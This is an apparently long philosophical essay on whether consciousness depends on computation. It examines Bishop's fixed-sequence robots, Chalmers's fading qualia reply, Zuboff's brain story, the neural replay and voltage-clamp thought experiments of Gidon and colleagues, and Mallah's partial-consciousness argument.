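A small example shows how much simpler a fixed-sequence component can be. Take a unit with two inputs, each of which is on or off, and suppose it fires only when both are on. At every step it faces one of four cases. Over four steps there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible input histories, and one of these actually occurs:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | on | on | off | on |
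| Second input | on | off | off | on |
| Output | fires | silent | silent | fires |

A functional replacement follows the unit's rule, so its outputs are correct for all 256 input histories. A fixed-sequence component needs only a clock and the list "fire, silent, silent, fire", which its maker chose to match one history. By luck, its outputs would also be correct for the eight other histories in which both inputs are on at steps 1 and 4 but not both on at step 2 or step 3. For the remaining 247, at least one output would be wrong.

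A unit with *n* on/off inputs has 2^(*nT*) possible input histories over *T* steps. With ten inputs and a hundred steps, there are more than 10^300 possible histories, whereas a fixed-sequence component for the same period needs a list of only a hundred entries.

During the actual history, the rest of the system behaves the same way with either part. The neighbouring units receive a signal at step 1, nothing at steps 2 and 3, and a signal at step 4, and they respond as usual. So if the only aim is to keep the rest of the brain going as before on this one occasion, the short list works as well as the rule.

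### Deleting a branch and ignoring an input

We can remove a part's sensitivity to its inputs in two ways, and the reversed argument is more vulnerable to objections with one than with the other. One way is to delete the instructions for cases that don't occur. At step 1, both of the unit's inputs are on, so deleting the other three cases leaves only the instruction "if both inputs are on, fire". This part still fires *because* its inputs are on. If one of them had been off, the part would have had no instruction to follow and might have stopped.

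A fixed-sequence component, however, fires at step 1 because its clock has reached step 1. It would also fire if someone cut both input wires. The difference is in what actually happens, not just in what would have happened, because the inputs cause the original unit to fire but cause nothing in the fixed-sequence component. That component's output matches its inputs only because someone arranged for it to.

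So Bishop's claim that neighbouring systems differ only in something that never happens is true if a change only deletes unused paths, but not if it introduces fixed-sequence components. A computationalist could accept that deleting unused paths doesn't change experience, and still think that experience depends on the causes and effects that fixed-sequence components remove.

Bishop does not distinguish the two. He describes each step as a deletion, but explains in a footnote that he replaces a branching transition with a linear one. He also agrees that R2 is no longer sensitive to its input. It is therefore unclear whether R2 still responds to the red square or has stopped responding to anything.

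This matters more if a machine has several parts that affect one another, as in Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata. On his website, Chalmers points out in a short response to Bishop that it is not obvious how the gradual change would work for such a machine, though he grants that some version may be possible. The two-switch wheel shows the difficulty. With the brake off, the left switch always takes the right switch's previous value, which is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1. Both cases of this rule occur during the run, so we can't delete either as unused. If someone flipped the right switch, the left one would still respond a second later, and nothing in the counter corresponds to that.

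Bishop could write a separate rule for every second of the run, much as he turns the wheel's loop into a straight line. At the second when the right switch is at 1, he could then delete the rule for 0. But the right switch being at 1 would still make the left switch go to 1. To break this link, we have to make the left switch follow the list 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and the right switch the list 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, whatever the other does. So in a machine like this, deletions alone don't get us from R1 to a rock. At some stage the parts have to stop responding to one another, as they do from the start in Mallah's version.

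### Whether beliefs would disappear too

Chalmers's main reply is that the fading qualia argument doesn't carry over to Bishop's series. The reply is on a webpage that he stopped updating in about 2005, but he notes there that he thinks he still stands by most of his responses.

Joe would be mistaken about a fading experience only because the chips preserve his functional organisation, and his beliefs with it. Bishop's deletions gradually turn a system that could respond to many situations into a "wind-up" system that can go through only one run. Chalmers thinks it plausible that this would gradually destroy the system's beliefs along with its experience. If so, a robot halfway to R2 would have a weaker experience of red and would not fully believe that it was seeing bright red, so it would not be mistaken in the way Joe would be.

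The reply relies on the common view that believing something involves having certain dispositions. A woman who believes that the bakery closes at six is disposed to leave home by half past five if she needs bread, to correct someone who gives her the wrong time, and to give up the belief if she sees a new sign on the door. She has these dispositions even on a day when she never thinks about the bakery. A machine that could only print "the bakery closes at six" at a set moment would have none of them, and it would be odd to say it believes this. R2's reports of a red square are like the machine's printout.

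Chalmers can accept assumption 2 on Mallah's list for functional replacements and reject it for fixed-sequence components. He accepts it on the grounds that a rational person would not be so badly mistaken, but this reason doesn't apply when the procedure also removes the person's beliefs.

Bishop had already discussed a related point with Peter Fletcher, a computing lecturer at Keele. Fletcher considered an automaton that recognises whether a string of symbols belongs to a simple language. He said that going through the right states on one occasion isn't enough for recognition, because it also matters what the automaton would have done with other strings. Bishop replied that recognising a string and having an experience are different properties, and that even if recognition needs this counterfactual sensitivity, experience does not.

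If so, R2 might experience red without recognising that anything is red. Bishop can accept this, but it makes his use of Chalmers's argument harder to defend. If R2 can't recognise an experience or form beliefs about it, R2 couldn't be wrong about the experience if it faded. Bishop would then have to rely on his other reason for rejecting fading, that unused states can't affect experience.

Chalmers grants that it may be hard to see how a system's experience could depend on what the system would have done. But he also finds it hard to see how *any* physical property could affect experience. He thinks the connection between the two is contingent, since the laws of nature could have been different, so he finds it fairly easy to accept that some of the relevant properties are dispositions. This answer suits his own view of consciousness better than a physicalist's, because a physicalist can't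 appeal to extra laws connecting matter with experience.

### The stuck frame store

Bishop argues directly that becoming insensitive to input makes no difference. R1 keeps the image from its sensor in a frame store, which holds a digital copy of it. Suppose the link between the sensor and the frame store breaks, so that the store always contains a red square. R1 will now report that the square is red whatever is in front of it, so it has become insensitive to input, like R2.

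But R1's program hasn't changed, and it reads the same numbers from the frame store as it would have anyway. Bishop says that R1 will keep functioning normally and that its experience must stay the same, much as a person might hallucinate something red. So losing sensitivity to input does not in itself affect experience.

Chalmers can agree with all of this. He replies that what matters is whether the system's *cognitive processes* are sensitive to how things might have gone, and those of a blind person still are. He compares an ordinary human, a blind human and a humanoid that someone has programmed to go through one particular series of brain states. He finds it most plausible that the first two are conscious and the humanoid isn't. The robot with the broken link resembles the blind human, as we can see by asking what each robot would do in two different situations:

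| | The square turns green | Someone writes a green square into the frame store |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Reports green | Reports green |
| R1 with a broken link | Reports red | Reports green |
| R2 | Reports red | Reports red |

The broken link cuts R1's program off from the world but leaves the program's branches in place, whereas R2 has no such branches. The frame-store case therefore doesn't show that R2 has the same experience as R1.

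But it suggests a more difficult case. Suppose we move the fixed signal further in, so that the robot has a stuck edge detector instead of a stuck frame store. The detector sends the rest of the program the signals it would have sent for a red square. Next we do the same with the part that distinguishes colours. Each time, everything further in keeps all its branches and receives its usual signals. If experience survives a fault in the frame store, a computationalist has to say how far in the fault can go before some of the experience is lost. The answer may depend on which parts of the program are responsible for the experience of red. But if these are different from the parts that form beliefs about experience, Chalmers's reply faces a problem.

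### Replacing vision before belief

Mallah grants that Chalmers's reply is reasonable if beliefs need counterfactual sensitivity. But he points out that surgeons could replace other areas of the brain first and leave intact the parts that form beliefs about experience. Suppose they replace only the areas that handle colour with fixed-sequence components. The person's belief-forming areas receive the signals they would have received from a normal brain looking at a red square, and they keep their full ability to respond to different signals. So on the face of it, the person still believes that he is seeing red.

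If his experience of red depends on the computation his colour areas used to carry out, he has lost the experience but still believes he has it. He is then mistaken about his own experience, as Joe would be. Chalmers's reply does not remove the mistake here, because the surgeons haven't touched the areas where the belief forms.

Chalmers could say that the belief depends on more of the brain than this. The belief that one is seeing red might need working colour areas, so replacing them would change the belief as well as the experience. This is possible, but it makes his original argument harder to apply. In that argument, Joe keeps all the beliefs that depend on organisation. Here, Chalmers would have to show that each belief about an experience disappears at the same rate as the experience, whatever order the surgeons work in. His reply gives no reason to expect this.

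He could also say that the experience survives because it depends only on the belief-forming areas, which are intact. But then most of the brain's computation would be irrelevant to the experience of red. Computationalists who think the brain's fine-grained organisation determines experience would find this hard to accept. Mallah's example therefore seems to be a problem for anyone who holds both that a rational person can't be badly wrong about his experience and that experience requires the right computation.

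### Saying the same about silicon

Mallah's other rejoinder is that an opponent of computationalism can copy Chalmers's reply. Someone who thinks that only biological neurons can support experience can answer that replacing them with silicon gradually destroys Joe's beliefs too, although Joe goes on talking as before. Joe would then be no more mistaken than the robots between R1 and R2.

Chalmers suggests that it isn't hard to accept that experience depends on dispositions, because every connection between matter and experience is equally mysterious. If that is right, it should not be hard to accept that it depends on carbon either. Mallah concludes that the fading qualia argument "has no force".

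That seems too strong. Chalmers has a reason to treat the two cases differently, because he characterises belief by what it does in a person's mental life. On this view, the deletions threaten the robot's beliefs because a fixed-sequence component does not preserve everything that beliefs do. A functional replacement does preserve all of this, so the silicon does not threaten Joe's beliefs.

Mallah thinks that dualists would reject this view of belief, since they hold that a zombie, a being that functions as we do but has no experience, would have no beliefs either. Chalmers, though a dualist, is willing to say that a belief can depend on function alone, but the replacement argument doesn't require his opponents to agree. Someone who thinks that real belief requires experience, or the right biology, can accept every step of the surgery and say that Joe is losing his beliefs along with his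 experience. The original argument therefore works only against people who already accept a functional account of belief.

### Compilers and conditional tests

At a conference in Tucson in 2006, Ron Chrisley criticised a different step of Bishop's argument. Bishop had said that neighbouring robots in the series differ only in states they never enter. But a program with a branch must carry out a test to decide which path to take. When Bishop deletes the unused path and replaces the branch with a simple transition, the robot no longer carries out the test. So the two robots differ in something that happens during the run.

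In the abstract for his talk, *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* (2006), Chrisley also denies that facts about what a system would have done are non-physical. Ordinary causal explanations in physics refer to such facts all the time. He adds that Bishop's reasoning would show too much, because it would imply that computational states can't explain anything. For example, we explain why a calculator displays 4 after someone enters 2 + 2 by saying that it adds, which implies that it would have displayed 5 if the person had entered 2 + 3. If only the actual run counted, the calculator would be no better an example of adding than a stone with "2 + 2" written on one side and "4" on the other.

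Bishop might accept this, because he thinks the computation a system performs depends on how an observer chooses to describe the system. But computationalists want computation to be an objective property that can explain the mind, so they have good reason to accept Chrisley's point.

Bishop (2009), in *Why Computers Can't Feel Pain*, restated the argument and answered the objection about tests. He now relied on the philosopher Tim Maudlin's principle that two systems engaged in precisely the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences, if any, during it. Chrisley had objected that R1 and R2 are not engaged in the same activity, so Bishop had to show that the missing tests make no difference.

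Bishop used the example of compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for a machine. Suppose the code says "if 11 is greater than 10, go to sequence A; otherwise go to sequence B". The condition is always true, so an optimising compiler, which is designed to make programs run faster, will replace the whole line with "go to sequence A". It can do the same if it determines that a variable will always be greater than 10. If carrying out a test mattered to experience, whether a robot was conscious could depend on which compiler its makers had used, which he thinks is absurd.

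He then described four robots, A to D, each with a red card in view and a value in memory that stands for the colour:

- In robot A, the value depends on the light that reaches the sensor.
- In robot B, a red light shines on the sensor permanently.
- In robot C, the sensor is faulty and always registers red.
- In robot D, the memory circuit itself always holds the value for red.

The robots are otherwise identical. He wanted these cases to show that carrying out a test whose result is already known and fixed can't affect experience.

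The compiler example is a good answer to someone who thinks that testing by itself produces experience. But an optimising compiler removes a test only when no possible input could change the result, so the compiled program responds to every input as the original would have. In contrast, a green square would have changed the results of the tests in R1, and Bishop's deletions remove the robot's ability to respond to one. A computationalist can therefore accept the compiler's changes and still object to Bishop's.

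Robots B, C and D raise the same issue as the stuck frame store, because something outside the program fixes the value the program reads. If someone repaired the fault or switched off the light, the program could respond to a different colour. Removing the test would take that ability away, even though the result would be the same while the fault lasted.

Bishop has continued to make this argument. In a later essay, he reduced it to the claim that if a suitably programmed computer really has experiences, then panpsychism is true. In a 2023 review of a paper on artificial consciousness, he wrote that any computational account of experience leads to a "vacuous" panpsychism, and cited a series of his papers from 2002 to 2021.

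## Recorded brain activity played back into neurons

Suppose a device makes every neuron in a person's brain fire exactly when it would have fired anyway. The neurons stay alive but no longer influence one another, so the brain seems to have stopped computing, much as Bishop's last robot had. Unlike the robot, it is still a human brain with the usual activity in its cells. The case is therefore also awkward for neuroscientists who think experience comes from neurons firing and have no particular view about computation. Like computationalists, they have to say whether the person still has experiences.

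### Zuboff's brain in a bath

Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981), a philosophical short story, is about a young man whose body is rotting, apart from his nervous system. His scientist friends put his brain in a nutrient bath and connect it to a machine that can produce any pattern of firing in it. They all believe that the pattern of firing determines what someone experiences, though they disagree about whether it causes the experience or is the experience. When they give the brain the pattern it would have had if he were looking through a hole in a frozen pond, they think he sees the pond.

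One night a drunken watchman stumbles, puts his arm into the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. The friends don't want to wait two months for it to heal, so they look for ways to carry on. Each new idea drops a condition that normally holds when someone has an experience:

| Condition dropped | What the friends propose |
|---|---|
| The hemispheres are next to each other | Wires will carry impulses across the gap |
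| Each hemisphere affects the other | Wires and radio are slightly too slow, so a programmed "impulse cartridge" will give each hemisphere the signals the other would have sent |
| The hemispheres work at the same time | One laboratory can run its half of the pattern today and the other can run its half tomorrow |
| The hemispheres face each other | Each can lie in its bath at any angle |

A man called Cassander worries that one of these conditions might be essential to experience. The others always answer with some version of the question of how the hemisphere would know the difference. They say that if they attached a mouth to the brain, the young man would tell them how much fun he was having.

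Ten centuries later, billions of people want to help, so each neuron gets its own bath, cartridge and attendant. The attendants are again careful to fire the neurons in the right order, although nobody remembers deciding that order matters.

The project ends because of two attendants, both called Spoilar. The first replaces his worn-out neuron with a new one of the same type. When another man's bath breaks, he realises that his own neuron could stand in for the lost one without being moved, because they have all agreed that position is irrelevant. In that case, one neuron could do the work of every neuron of its type. It would need to fire only once, since a neuron has no way of registering whether it has fired before, or in what order. A single firing of one neuron of each type would then produce every possible experience, and such firings happen all the time in anyone's head.

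The other Spoilar notices that the attendants' own heads already contain all the firings that any experience needs. If scattered firings are enough for experience, then his own experiences, including the ones that taught him about neurons, might consist of nothing more. He would then have no reason to trust the theory that led him to this conclusion.

Zuboff doesn't say which of Cassander's conditions we should have kept, only that Cassander must be right to some extent. But the friends' standard answer to him looks weak. They say a neuron can't register whether its neighbours are close or whether they fire at the same time, but it also can't register whether it has neighbours at all. A pattern of firing is a relation among many neurons, so it could matter to an experience even if being part of it makes no difference to any single neuron.

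Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter (1981), in *The Mind's I*, make a similar point with a parody: by the same reasoning, we could print the alphabet once and never need to print another book. They also object that somebody would have to invent the cartridges' contents, as if strikes had shut down every television station and a company posted everyone a cartridge with ten channels of made-up news, weather and soap opera. They think that inventing a realistic world from scratch is impossible in practice. This objection is less serious if someone can copy the signals from a brain that is already having the experience.

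### Recording a brain and replaying it

*Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) uses Zuboff's story again with this change. It relies on the voltage clamp, a standard laboratory technique in which an amplifier compares a neuron's voltage with a target and injects enough current to hold it there. The target can be a recording of an action potential, the brief electrical spike neurons use to signal. Researchers have replayed a spike this way at a giant synapse in the squid, and the receiving cell responded almost exactly as it had to the original. Doing this to a whole brain is a long way off. The largest electrode array the paper mentions had 65,536 channels, and a human brain has over a million times as many neurons.

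In the thought experiment, a participant looks at a green light and presses a button when she consciously sees it. Meanwhile, equipment records every action potential in her brain. The working hypothesis is that these action potentials cause her experience. Her brain is then changed in three steps, and the question after each one is whether she still experiences green.

In Step 1, amplifiers clamp the cell body of every neuron and play the recording back. During the recording, a spike in one neuron helped cause a spike in the next. Now the amplifiers cause both spikes and override any signal that passes between the neurons. The neurons that control her hand fire too, so she presses the button and seems to report seeing green. Readers who think she doesn't see green have to reject the working hypothesis, because on their view the same firing came with an experience the first time but not the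 second. Those who think she does see it go on to the next step.

In Step 2, the experimenters disconnect the neurons from each other by shining light on the brain, which disables the light-sensitive receptors they have put in every synapse. The firing stays the same because the amplifiers control it, and she presses the button again because her connections to the spinal cord still work. Anyone who says yes at Step 1 but no at Step 2 must think that synapses contribute something to experience besides their effect on firing.

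In Step 3, surgeons cut out the visual cortex, keep it alive and play the recording back into both pieces of brain. They can leave the cortex in place or move it away. If blocking the synapses with light made no difference, it is hard to see why cutting them would. If cutting makes no difference but moving the tissue does, then distance matters, and the size of an animal's brain may affect its consciousness. Readers who think the brain still sees green have to allow further cuts, until it consists of single neurons scattered around the world. They must then accept that these neurons together see green, or reject the hypothesis.

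Pylyshyn replaced the tissue but kept the causes and effects among the neurons. Gidon and colleagues point out that they do the opposite, at least in the first two steps. The case therefore matters to people who resist Pylyshyn's argument by saying that only biological neurons will do. The participant's neurons are biological and fire normally. If these people say that her neurons must also affect one another, they accept that organisation matters, though they can still insist that it must be an organisation of neurons.

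The authors suspect that such a requirement may be an ad hoc way to avoid scattered minds. They ask why the brain should differ from the stomach or the heart. If someone recorded a stomach's activity, including its release of enzymes, and replayed it in the same stomach, the stomach would digest food. A heart would likewise pump blood if its recorded activity were replayed in it.

But a replayed heart pumps only because its cells still squeeze the same blood. If surgeons sent the cells to a thousand laboratories, each cell would still twitch at the right moment, but no blood would move. So the comparison gives some support to answering yes at Step 1 and no at Step 3, and people who answer this way aren't necessarily treating the brain as a special case. The comparison is limited because we don't know what neurons have to do together to produce an experience, as we do for heart cells pumping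 blood.

### What theories of consciousness imply about replay

Gidon and colleagues use the steps to test existing theories. The table gives their verdicts:

| Theory | What it connects with consciousness | Does she still see green? |
|---|---|---|
| Crick and Koch's theory | Firing by particular neurons | Yes, at every step |
| Recurrent processing theory | Feedback between areas of the cortex | Yes, if feedback matters only for the firing it causes |
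| Global workspace theory | Broadcasting information across the brain | Nothing in the theory rules it out |
| Higher-order theories | Processing that represents one's own mental states | Nothing in the theories rules it out |
| Electromagnetic field theories | The brain's electromagnetic field | Perhaps not after Step 3, which alters the field |
| Integrated information theory (IIT) | The repertoire of possible causes and effects among the neurons | No, from Step 1 |

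They admit that their own theory, about how certain neurons in the cortex combine their inputs, does not settle the question. Searle's view does not settle it either until someone specifies which of the brain's causal powers matter. For example, if the power that matters is the conduction of a spike along a neuron's own fibre, replay preserves it.

The verdict on global workspace theory seems doubtful. Broadcasting means that some parts of the brain send information to others, which use it. During replay, the receiving neurons would fire in the same way whatever the sending neurons did, so they aren't using any information, and no broadcasting occurs even though the activity that normally accompanies it does. Recurrent processing theorists could say the same about feedback. If so, both theories, like IIT, imply a no at Step 1, although their published versions may not make this clear.

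The answers also have practical consequences. If replay preserves experience, researchers who replayed the brain activity of an animal in agony would hurt it again, but if replay removes experience, the animal would writhe without feeling anything. If experience requires neurons to affect one another, there may also be a limit to how much of a blind person's visual cortex an implant can usefully control, and a more precise implant that exceeded this limit could leave the person seeing less.

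### Memory and the source of the firing

Neuroscientist Anna Schapiro described a similar thought experiment on Twitter, in which someone waves at a mirror for 30 seconds and then undergoes the replay. SelfAwarePatterns' *How much can we change the causality of the brain and keep consciousness?* (2022) gives the results of her poll. About 70 per cent of respondents thought the person would still see themselves waving during a simple replay. This fell to 28 per cent with the synapses blocked, 24 per cent with the neurons in different laboratories, and 11 per cent when a mix-up over time zones put the firings in the wrong order. The biggest drop came when the synapses were blocked, which doesn't change the firing, so many respondents seem to think that more than firing matters. A Twitter poll can't establish whether they are right.

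The post makes the same distinction, arguing that being conscious of something involves connecting it with memories and being able to remember it afterwards. The person might remember the replay if their synapses were working. If the synapses were blocked, they would remember nothing, as if they had blacked out, and no later report could show that they had felt anything.

This requirement seems too strong, because people can apparently be in pain under some sedatives and not remember it later. Gidon and colleagues also say that experimenters could record and replay other brain processes, such as changes in calcium or the release of neurotransmitters. If they also replayed the changes that store memories, the person would remember the episode. The post's argument would then have to rely on how those memories came about.

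Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, conjectures instead that conscious states depend only on which neural activity occurs, not on what causes it, so replaying the activity would be enough to produce the experience. His evidence is that surgeons who stimulate the brains of awake patients can produce emotions, visual images and a desire to act. These results show that an electrode can start an experience, but not that the experience would still occur if electrodes caused all of the neural activity, because most of the patient's brain is still responding to the stimulation in its normal way.

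### A replayed brain no longer computes

Computationalists can answer no at Step 1 without adding anything to their view, because the clamps in effect turn every neuron into a fixed-sequence component, and the brain loses the counterfactual sensitivity that computing requires. In the comments on the blog post, SelfAwarePatterns likewise distinguishes a system whose states change because of an algorithm from one whose states change because someone is playing a recording.

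Other writers have given this answer about recordings in general. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) reports an objection by the philosopher Colin Klein to a thought experiment in which a machine reads its successive states from a recording. Klein says this machine is a special case of an oracle machine, which can look up answers without working them out. Here the answers come from a computation that something else has already done, so the machine isn't running the kind of computation that might support consciousness.

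*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) also holds that a replayed system has too little of this sensitivity, and that attaching machinery that stays idle throughout the run cannot restore it.

So the 2022 thought experiment doesn't refute computationalism. It is mainly a problem for people who think firing alone is enough for consciousness. But a later paper by the same researchers accepts that replay ruins the computation, and tries to use this against computationalism.

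### Five simulated neurons

*Does neural computation feel like something?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025) describes a computer simulation of an "artificial subject" with a very small brain. A light sensor serves as its eyes. Two input nodes stand for the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eyes to the visual cortex. The cortex consists of five identical neurons, *a* to *e*, connected in a ring so that each receives signals from the three before it. For example, *d* receives signals from *a*, *b* and *c*.

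One input node drives neuron *a* and the other drives neuron *b*. A green light turns on both nodes, and *a* and *b* together set off the rest of the cortex. A red light makes only *b* fire and a blue light makes only *a* fire, and neither neuron alone can set off the others. The whole cortex therefore fires for green but not for red or blue, which the authors call "hue-computation".

They recorded the voltage of all five neurons at every time step while the green light was on, and then replayed the recording into the same neurons. They considered two ways to do this. A feedforward replay ignores what a neuron is doing and overwrites its voltage. A feedback replay works like a real voltage clamp, measuring the neuron's voltage and injecting current only if the voltage starts to depart from the recording. The table shows how the feedback version behaved:

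| Light | Clamp | Neurons that fire | Current from the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Off | All five | None |
| Red | Off | Only *b* | None |
| None | On | All five | Replaces the missing input to *a* and *b* |
| Red | On | All five | Replaces the missing input to *a* |
| Green | On | All five | None |

With the clamp on, the cortex goes through the same states whatever the color of the light. According to the paper, its computation has degenerated into a fixed sequence because the cortex no longer distinguishes green from red.

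But the first and last rows describe the same events in the brain. The light is green, the neurons have the same voltages, and each neuron helps make the others fire in the usual way. The clamp injects no current because it has nothing to correct. The authors call the first row "Nothing type I", because the amplifier is off, and the last row "Nothing type II", because the amplifier is on but does nothing. They call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser" because it removes only the brain's ability to respond differently to a different light.

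If the computation produces the experience of green, then switching on the amplifier should change or end that experience. The paper calls it paradoxical that doing nothing to a brain could have this effect, and presents the paradox as a reason to doubt that consciousness arises from computation.

The simulation shows how replay affects a computation. It does not measure experience, and the argument does not require that five simulated neurons can see green. Hue-computation is a placeholder for whatever computation the reader thinks produces consciousness. The argument would work equally well without the simulation, but the simulation makes it easy to check that the current is zero.

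An idle clamp makes a better case against the computationalist than Bishop's deletions or ordinary fixed-sequence components, because it leaves all the actual causes and effects among the neurons in place. A computationalist can object that the other two change what actually happens during the run.

Biological neurons are noisy, so they wouldn't respond to a second green light in exactly the same way. Gidon and colleagues say that the replay would cancel the new noise and restore the recorded noise. If so, the clamp would constantly inject small currents, and the two cases would no longer be physically alike inside the brain. Their paradox requires a brain that repeats itself exactly, or at least happens to do so for a while. This doesn't make the case incoherent, but in practice a clamped brain would always differ from an unclamped one in what actually happens.

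### Whether the clamp is part of the brain

The argument also depends on what we count as part of the system. If we count only the neurons, they still have all their connections and would respond to red as before if someone removed the clamp. A computationalist could say that the neurons still have the right organisation, and that the clamp would only stop them from showing it. Similarly, a wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if someone dropped the box. On this view, the idle clamp doesn't change experience, and the paradox disappears.

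The paper anticipates a version of this reply. It describes the brain as a Turing machine, an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. A feedforward replay ignores the table, while a feedback replay lets the machine use it but overwrites, or clamps, any step that differs from the recording. Given a different tape, the clamped machine can no longer reach the states it would have reached without the clamp. The paper concludes that the clamp has changed the table and is therefore part of the machine.

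That is a fair description of the brain and clamp together, but a computationalist thinks that the brain is conscious, and the brain is only one part of this larger machine. The paper says that a pair of glasses that turned everything green would leave the computation behind the experience intact, although the subject would then respond to every light as if it were green. Glasses sit between the world and the brain, whereas the clamp can interfere with every neuron. Still, the glasses show that a device can limit what a person would do without becoming part of the computation that matters. The paper needs a reason to count the clamp as part of that computation, and the Turing machine doesn't provide one.

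They compare the clamp to a device in a thought experiment that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Jones plans to commit an immoral act, and someone has secretly implanted a monitor in his brain that will make him do it if he is about to change his mind. Jones goes ahead by himself, so the monitor never intervenes. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for the act even though he couldn't have avoided it. They ask whether a functionalist could agree that Jones is responsible if a counterfactual eraser had left him less conscious, or not conscious at all. A functionalist who regards the eraser as external to Jones can say that his consciousness never changed.

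The paper treats IIT more leniently. It argues that IIT also implies that the idle clamp reduces consciousness, because consciousness in IIT depends on what the neurons *could* do to one another. The paper does not count this as a formal challenge to IIT, which ties consciousness to what a system *is*, whereas functionalism ties it to what a system *does*. But computationalists like Chalmers also define a system's organisation by what its parts would do in every possible state. If proponents of IIT can accept that an idle device changes what a system is, so can computationalists, and the result is equally strange for both.

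The paper ends by suggesting that experience may depend on "natural counterfactuals", which come from the physical make-up of the brain. It says that nobody can erase these without altering the brain's structure or dynamics, but also that the clamp leaves the brain's physical make-up and the interactions among its neurons unchanged. On this view, the clamped brain should keep its natural counterfactuals and its experience of green. A computationalist can reason in the same way, since the neurons' ability to distinguish green from red also comes from their physical make-up and connections, which the idle clamp has not changed.

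## The reply that consciousness would become partial

Fixed-sequence components and idle clamps both lead to disputes about what the added device contributes. Mallah considers the substitute parts a distraction. In his 2009 manuscript, he imagines removing parts of a brain without replacing them, and he thinks this simpler case shows what is wrong with both replacement arguments.

### A brain with parts missing

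Suppose surgeons remove a small piece of a conscious person's brain. Losing that piece's signals would normally change how the neurons around the gap behave, but here the same signals reach them from outside at the right times, so every remaining neuron fires as it would have in the intact brain. The surgeons repeat this piece by piece until none of the brain is left.

Near the end of the series, too few neurons remain to support any thought, so the person's experience can't have stayed the same throughout. Mallah also finds it implausible that it all vanished at one particular removal, so he concludes that it must dwindle along the way. In the middle of the series the person has partial consciousness, with some of his experiences missing and the rest unchanged.

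He can't notice this, because noticing that he had lost his colour vision would require a change in the activity of his remaining neurons, and there is none. If the surgeons remove the visual areas before the areas that form beliefs about experience, he goes on falsely believing that he sees until they remove those areas too.

Three of the four assumptions behind the replacement arguments hold here. The false one is assumption 2, that because the person can't notice a change in his experience, it does not change.

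A higher-order theorist might dispute the example of vision, because on some higher-order theories someone who represents himself as seeing red experiences red even if his visual areas are gone. But the surgeons eventually remove the areas that do the representing, and he doesn't notice that either. Assumption 2 therefore fails on these theories as well, though the person might never have a false belief.

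Someone could also insist that experience stays whole until one crucial removal. *Mind is uncountable*, a forum post about cutting a brain in two one nerve fibre at a time, assumes that tiny physical changes make only tiny mental differences. Commenters objected that a ball at the top of a hill can roll either way after the slightest push, and that a neuron fires only when its input passes a threshold. These are reasonable objections to the general rule, but they don't help much here, because a ball or a neuron that passes a threshold then behaves differently, whereas the remaining neurons in Mallah's case do exactly what they would have done anyway. Even if experience were lost suddenly, the remaining brain would not register the loss.

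### Adding 23 and 45

Mallah illustrates partial consciousness with mental arithmetic. Someone adds 23 and 45 in her head and thinks, "23 plus 45 equals 68. I didn't need to carry the one." Suppose one set of neurons handles the ones column and another handles the tens. (Mallah doesn't claim that real brains divide the work like this.) If surgeons remove the neurons for the ones column and supply the signals those neurons would have sent, the thought becomes "2_ plus 4_ equals 6_. I didn't need to carry the one."

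The blanks are only in our description, and the person isn't aware of any gap. She thinks she has added a pair of two-digit numbers, and she is as satisfied with the result as she would be if her brain were intact. But she doesn't know that 3 plus 5 equals 8. The ones column affects the tens column only by determining whether to carry. If the outside signal had wrongly indicated a carry, she would have reached "7_" and been just as satisfied.

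Partial consciousness differs from the fading that Chalmers described, in which Joe's whole experience gets weaker. In the example of the sum, fading would make every digit faint, while in Mallah's version some digits are missing and the rest are as clear as before. A person who had lost his colour areas might still hear the crowd at full volume and have the full headache. Unlike Searle's patient, Mallah's never thinks that he is going blind, so Mallah doesn't have to explain how unchanged neurons could produce that thought.

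Some fading may still occur within each piece. The colour areas contain many neurons, and it would be odd if removing one of them took away all experience of colour. Mallah allows that experience might become "fuzzy" as parts are removed. The mistake is also no smaller than Joe's, since someone who believes he sees bright red is further from the truth if he sees nothing than if he sees pink. Mallah accepts the mistake because he sees no plausible way to avoid it in a brain that shrinks to nothing.

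### Inert parts in the gaps

Mallah then imagines filling the gaps with mentally inert parts, which send the right signals to the surrounding neurons but can't support consciousness. For example, if minds required a special non-physical substance, an inert part might work just like the original but lack the substance. The remaining normal neurons are the same as those in the partial brain and are doing the same things, so the person would have the same partial consciousness as before.

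In the addition example, the neurons for the tens column would work in the same way in all four of these cases:

| What is in the ones column | What it does with 3 and 5 | Signal to the tens column | Result in the tens column |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original neurons | Adds them | No carry | 6 |
| A functional replacement | Adds them | No carry | 6 |
| A fixed-sequence component | Ignores them and produces "8, no carry" | No carry | 6 |
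| Nothing | Nothing | No carry, from outside | 6 |

The functional replacement would correctly add any of the 100 possible pairs of digits in the ones column, while the fixed-sequence component would be right only for the nine pairs that add up to 8. But the tens column receives the same signal in every row, so nothing the person thinks based on that signal can show which row she is in.

This is why Mallah thinks both replacement arguments fail. Someone who believes that only neurons can support experience can say that silicon chips are inert, and that the series from the person to Robot consists of ever smaller partial brains. A computationalist can say the same about fixed-sequence components. In both cases the person would behave normally and notice nothing, as the replacement arguments describe.

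Neither argument, therefore, establishes its conclusion. Mallah has not shown that silicon is inert, or that fixed-sequence components are. Computationalists can resist the reversed argument, but they lose the original as support for their view. Mallah, himself a functionalist, doesn't seem to consider this a great loss. He thinks physicalists tend to accept functionalism anyway, and that the fading qualia argument was mainly useful for persuading dualists.

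Mallah thinks this also helps computationalists. Many people doubt that computation could produce experience because their experience seems to have qualities that no computation could explain. He argues that if a brain can be wrong about whether it has visual experience at all, its belief in such qualities isn't strong evidence that they exist.

Bishop also argues that his robots keep their experience because unused program paths can't affect it. The partial-brain argument doesn't answer this, because removing a working part of a brain changes what actually happens.

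### Where the signals come from

Something has to produce the missing parts' signals, so those parts might seem to have come back in another form. If a computer simulates the missing areas and sends their outputs through a cable, a computationalist should say that those areas have been replaced rather than removed. The person's experience might then be complete, with part of its basis outside the skull.

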